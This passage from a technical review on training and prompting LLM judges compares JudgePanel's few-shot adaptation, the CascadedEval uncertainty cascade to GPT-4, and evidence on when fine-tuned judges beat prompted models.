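A developer may not have thousands of graded answers. Qian and colleagues designed JudgePanel, a 14-billion-parameter judge, to adapt to a new subject with only 200 to 500 graded answers. It learns from written discussions in which several larger models debate a pair of answers and agree on a verdict. The researchers keep only the discussions that reach the correct verdict. They first trained the judge on about 8,500 of these, using SFT and then reinforcement learning.

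Adapting the judge to a new subject involves running the panel on a small labelled set from that subject, keeping the correct discussions, and training briefly with LoRA. The training takes about five minutes on eight large GPUs.

| Accuracy (%) | JudgeBench | RewardBench | RM-Bench | PPE (real users' preferences) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 74.5 | 91.3 | 87.5 | 45.6 |
| After adaptation | 77.9 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 46.7 |

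The gains are modest but appear on all four tests. The adaptation labels came from related datasets rather than the benchmarks, and a Qwen model generated the incorrect answers in some of those datasets, so labels from the target task might help more. Gains levelled off beyond 500 examples.

The earlier, broader training accounts for most of the improvement, raising accuracy on RM-Bench from 72.3% to 87.5%. Learning from discussions was an important part of this. With SFT alone, a judge trained on the discussions scored 83.8%, compared with 76.3% for one trained only on labels.

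Explanations lowered accuracy when Huang and colleagues retrained JudgeLM. This may be because o1-preview was given the score and wrote explanations to fit it, while JudgePanel's discussions had to reach the verdict. The base models and data also differ. *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the gains from ordinary SFT shrank as the share of examples that require reasoning rose, which is another reason to train on reasoning.

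The adapted judge still depends on the panel to write its training discussions. The panel scored 94.5% on RewardBench, so a developer with the time and computing power to run it on every answer has little reason to train the smaller judge, JudgePanel. The main reason to use JudgePanel is to save time and computing power, since it took about half as long per verdict as the panel.

### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger model

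The repairs discussed so far, like continued training on new answers, bias-aware training or reweighting the scores, all change the judge. Huang and colleagues propose leaving it as it is and using it only where it seems reliable. Their method, CascadedEval, has four steps:

1. The trained judge writes its judgement $y$ of an input $x$. At each of the $T$ words, it gives every word $v$ in its vocabulary a probability. The average entropy of these probabilities measures its uncertainty:

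$$U(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \ln p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

2. The base model processes the same judgement, which gives a second uncertainty score.
3. Subtracting the base model's uncertainty from the judge's gives $U(\theta_{\text{judge}}) - U(\theta_{\text{base}})$. A low value means that judge training made the model more certain about this item, which suggests that the item resembles the training data.
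4. The judge keeps the half of the items with the lowest values, and GPT-4 judges the rest.

The table shows average accuracy over four test sets: SALAD-Bench and the JudgeLM, PandaLM and Auto-J tests. The third column shows the expected accuracy if a random half of the cases is sent to GPT-4, which is midway between the two models' own scores.

| Judge | Alone (%) | Random half to GPT-4 (%) | Less certain half to GPT-4 (%) | GPT-4 alone (%) |
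|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 69.7 | 74.3 | 77.5 | 78.9 |
| Auto-J-13B | 69.1 | 74.0 | 77.2 | 78.9 |

So more than half of the gain comes from having GPT-4 do half the judging. Giving it the uncertain half adds about 3 points, which is worthwhile because it takes little extra effort.

The SALAD-Bench results are suspect, though. JudgeLM was right on 91.6% of the half it kept, so the combined score would be 95.8% if GPT-4 made no mistakes on the other half, but the paper reports 96.4%. Without that test set, the average is 65.3% for JudgeLM alone, 71.2% for the cascade and 72.3% for GPT-4, so the method still looks useful.

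Subtracting the base model's uncertainty seems to matter little, so a developer could probably skip that step. On average across the four tests, it changed JudgeLM's accuracy on the half it kept from 79.6% to 79.1%, and Auto-J's from 73.6% to 74.0%.

The main weakness is that the judge is sometimes confident when it is wrong. On PandaLM's test, JudgeLM misjudged about 20% of the items it kept, so about one item in ten overall was an error that GPT-4 never checked. Shortcuts make this worse. A judge that has learned to prefer long answers is likely to be most certain when one answer is much longer, even if that answer is wrong. Comparing its certainty with the base model's doesn't help, because the training that taught it the shortcut also made it more certain.

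The fixed 50% cut-off is also a problem because the judge still keeps half of the items even if a new generator makes all of them unfamiliar. A sensible precaution is to have people check a random sample of the items the judge keeps, and to send more items to the stronger model if the error rate is too high.

### What the successes have in common

The clearest common factor in the cases where training works is training data that match the target task. In the exam study, the same models and training method gave an average error of 1.90 marks when the training data came from the exam being graded and 3.57 when they came from the other exam.

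It also helps if the labels come from the people whose judgement the developer wants. The exam-grading models learned from marks given by the course's own graders. When Habibullah and colleagues added a task-by-task breakdown written by Gemini to each training example, the average error on the machine-learning exam rose from 3.41 to 4.15 marks. The critique judge learned almost entirely from one expert's ratings, so it has probably learned that expert's standards, including any quirks.

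A narrow target reduces the amount of data needed, but training on a broad range of tasks can also work. *J1* used reinforcement learning to train judges on a broad mix of tasks, with and without checkable answers. Its 32-billion-parameter judge outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini and o3, which were strong models in early 2025. JudgePanel's general training was also broad.

Matched data and a narrow target aren't always enough. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (Huynh, Guerin and Callwood, 2026) used 1,001 interview answers from applicants to healthcare courses, with expert scores for nine qualities such as empathy. The best fine-tuned model, Llama-3.1-8B, reached an average QWK of 0.32, while a much larger model prompted with three scored examples for each quality reached 0.62.

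Huynh and colleagues mainly blame the rubric, which describes broad qualities and stays the same for every interview question. The scores also give the model little to learn from, since 85% of them are 4, 5 or 6 on a seven-point scale. Model size probably contributes to the gap, but it can't be a general obstacle, because the same Llama model learned to grade the exams about as well as a person. For the exams, it had a detailed rubric, a reference solution and about four times as many examples.

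Label quality may also matter. Huynh and colleagues describe human interview scoring as inconsistent. When Cooper and colleagues had several people rate the same 52 critiques, the raters' first ratings had ranking errors of only 0.007 to 0.024 against the average they settled on after discussion. A few hundred labels that reliable may train a judge better than a thousand noisy ones.

### Training or prompting?

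For most new grading tasks, it is better to start with a prompted general model. It needs no training data, and the developer can change the criteria by editing the prompt. Even a small labelled set can take a long time to produce. Cooper and colleagues spent 5 to 15 minutes on each short critique, so 343 ratings would take about 30 to 85 hours.

The prompt doesn't have to be elaborate. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of prompting on four expert-graded benchmarks. A single prompt with one rubric gave the largest and most consistent reduction in error, while automatic prompt optimisation often added noise or overfitted to synthetic data. Huynh and colleagues, however, raised QWK on one interview question from 0.36 to 0.53 by cleaning up the transcript and using a separate prompt for each quality, perhaps because giving nine scores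 at once is harder than giving one.

Strong prompted models can match the successful trained judges. On the computer-vision exam, Gemini 3 Flash, which was only prompted, had an average error of 1.64 marks, compared with 1.75 to 2.01 for the five trained models, whose figures cover only the held-out students. But Claude Opus 5, another leading model, had an error of 3.54 marks, significantly worse than a human grader's, so developers have to test the model they plan to use on their own task.

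*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) used judges to supply training rewards and found that a prompted GPT-OSS-120B generally did slightly better than a fine-tuned Llama judge. Biskupski and Kleber's tests on custom criteria suggest that a specialised judge from someone else is an even weaker option.

Training makes more sense when the same narrow task comes up thousands of times and suitable labels already exist, as they do after a large exam. It can also make sense when the answers can't be sent to an outside service. *SLMJury* found that small general models are good enough for some tasks, but in the exam study, none of the 17 open models reached the human standard on the computer-vision exam with the default prompt. Training brought five small ones up to that standard.

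Adding two worked examples per question to the prompt lowered one 30-billion-parameter model's error on that exam from 4.50 to 3.34 marks. Gemini had scored those examples, so a school could try this before collecting any training data. But examples can also make a judge worse, as they did for GPT-4 on PandaLM's test, so the school would still need some human marks to check the result.
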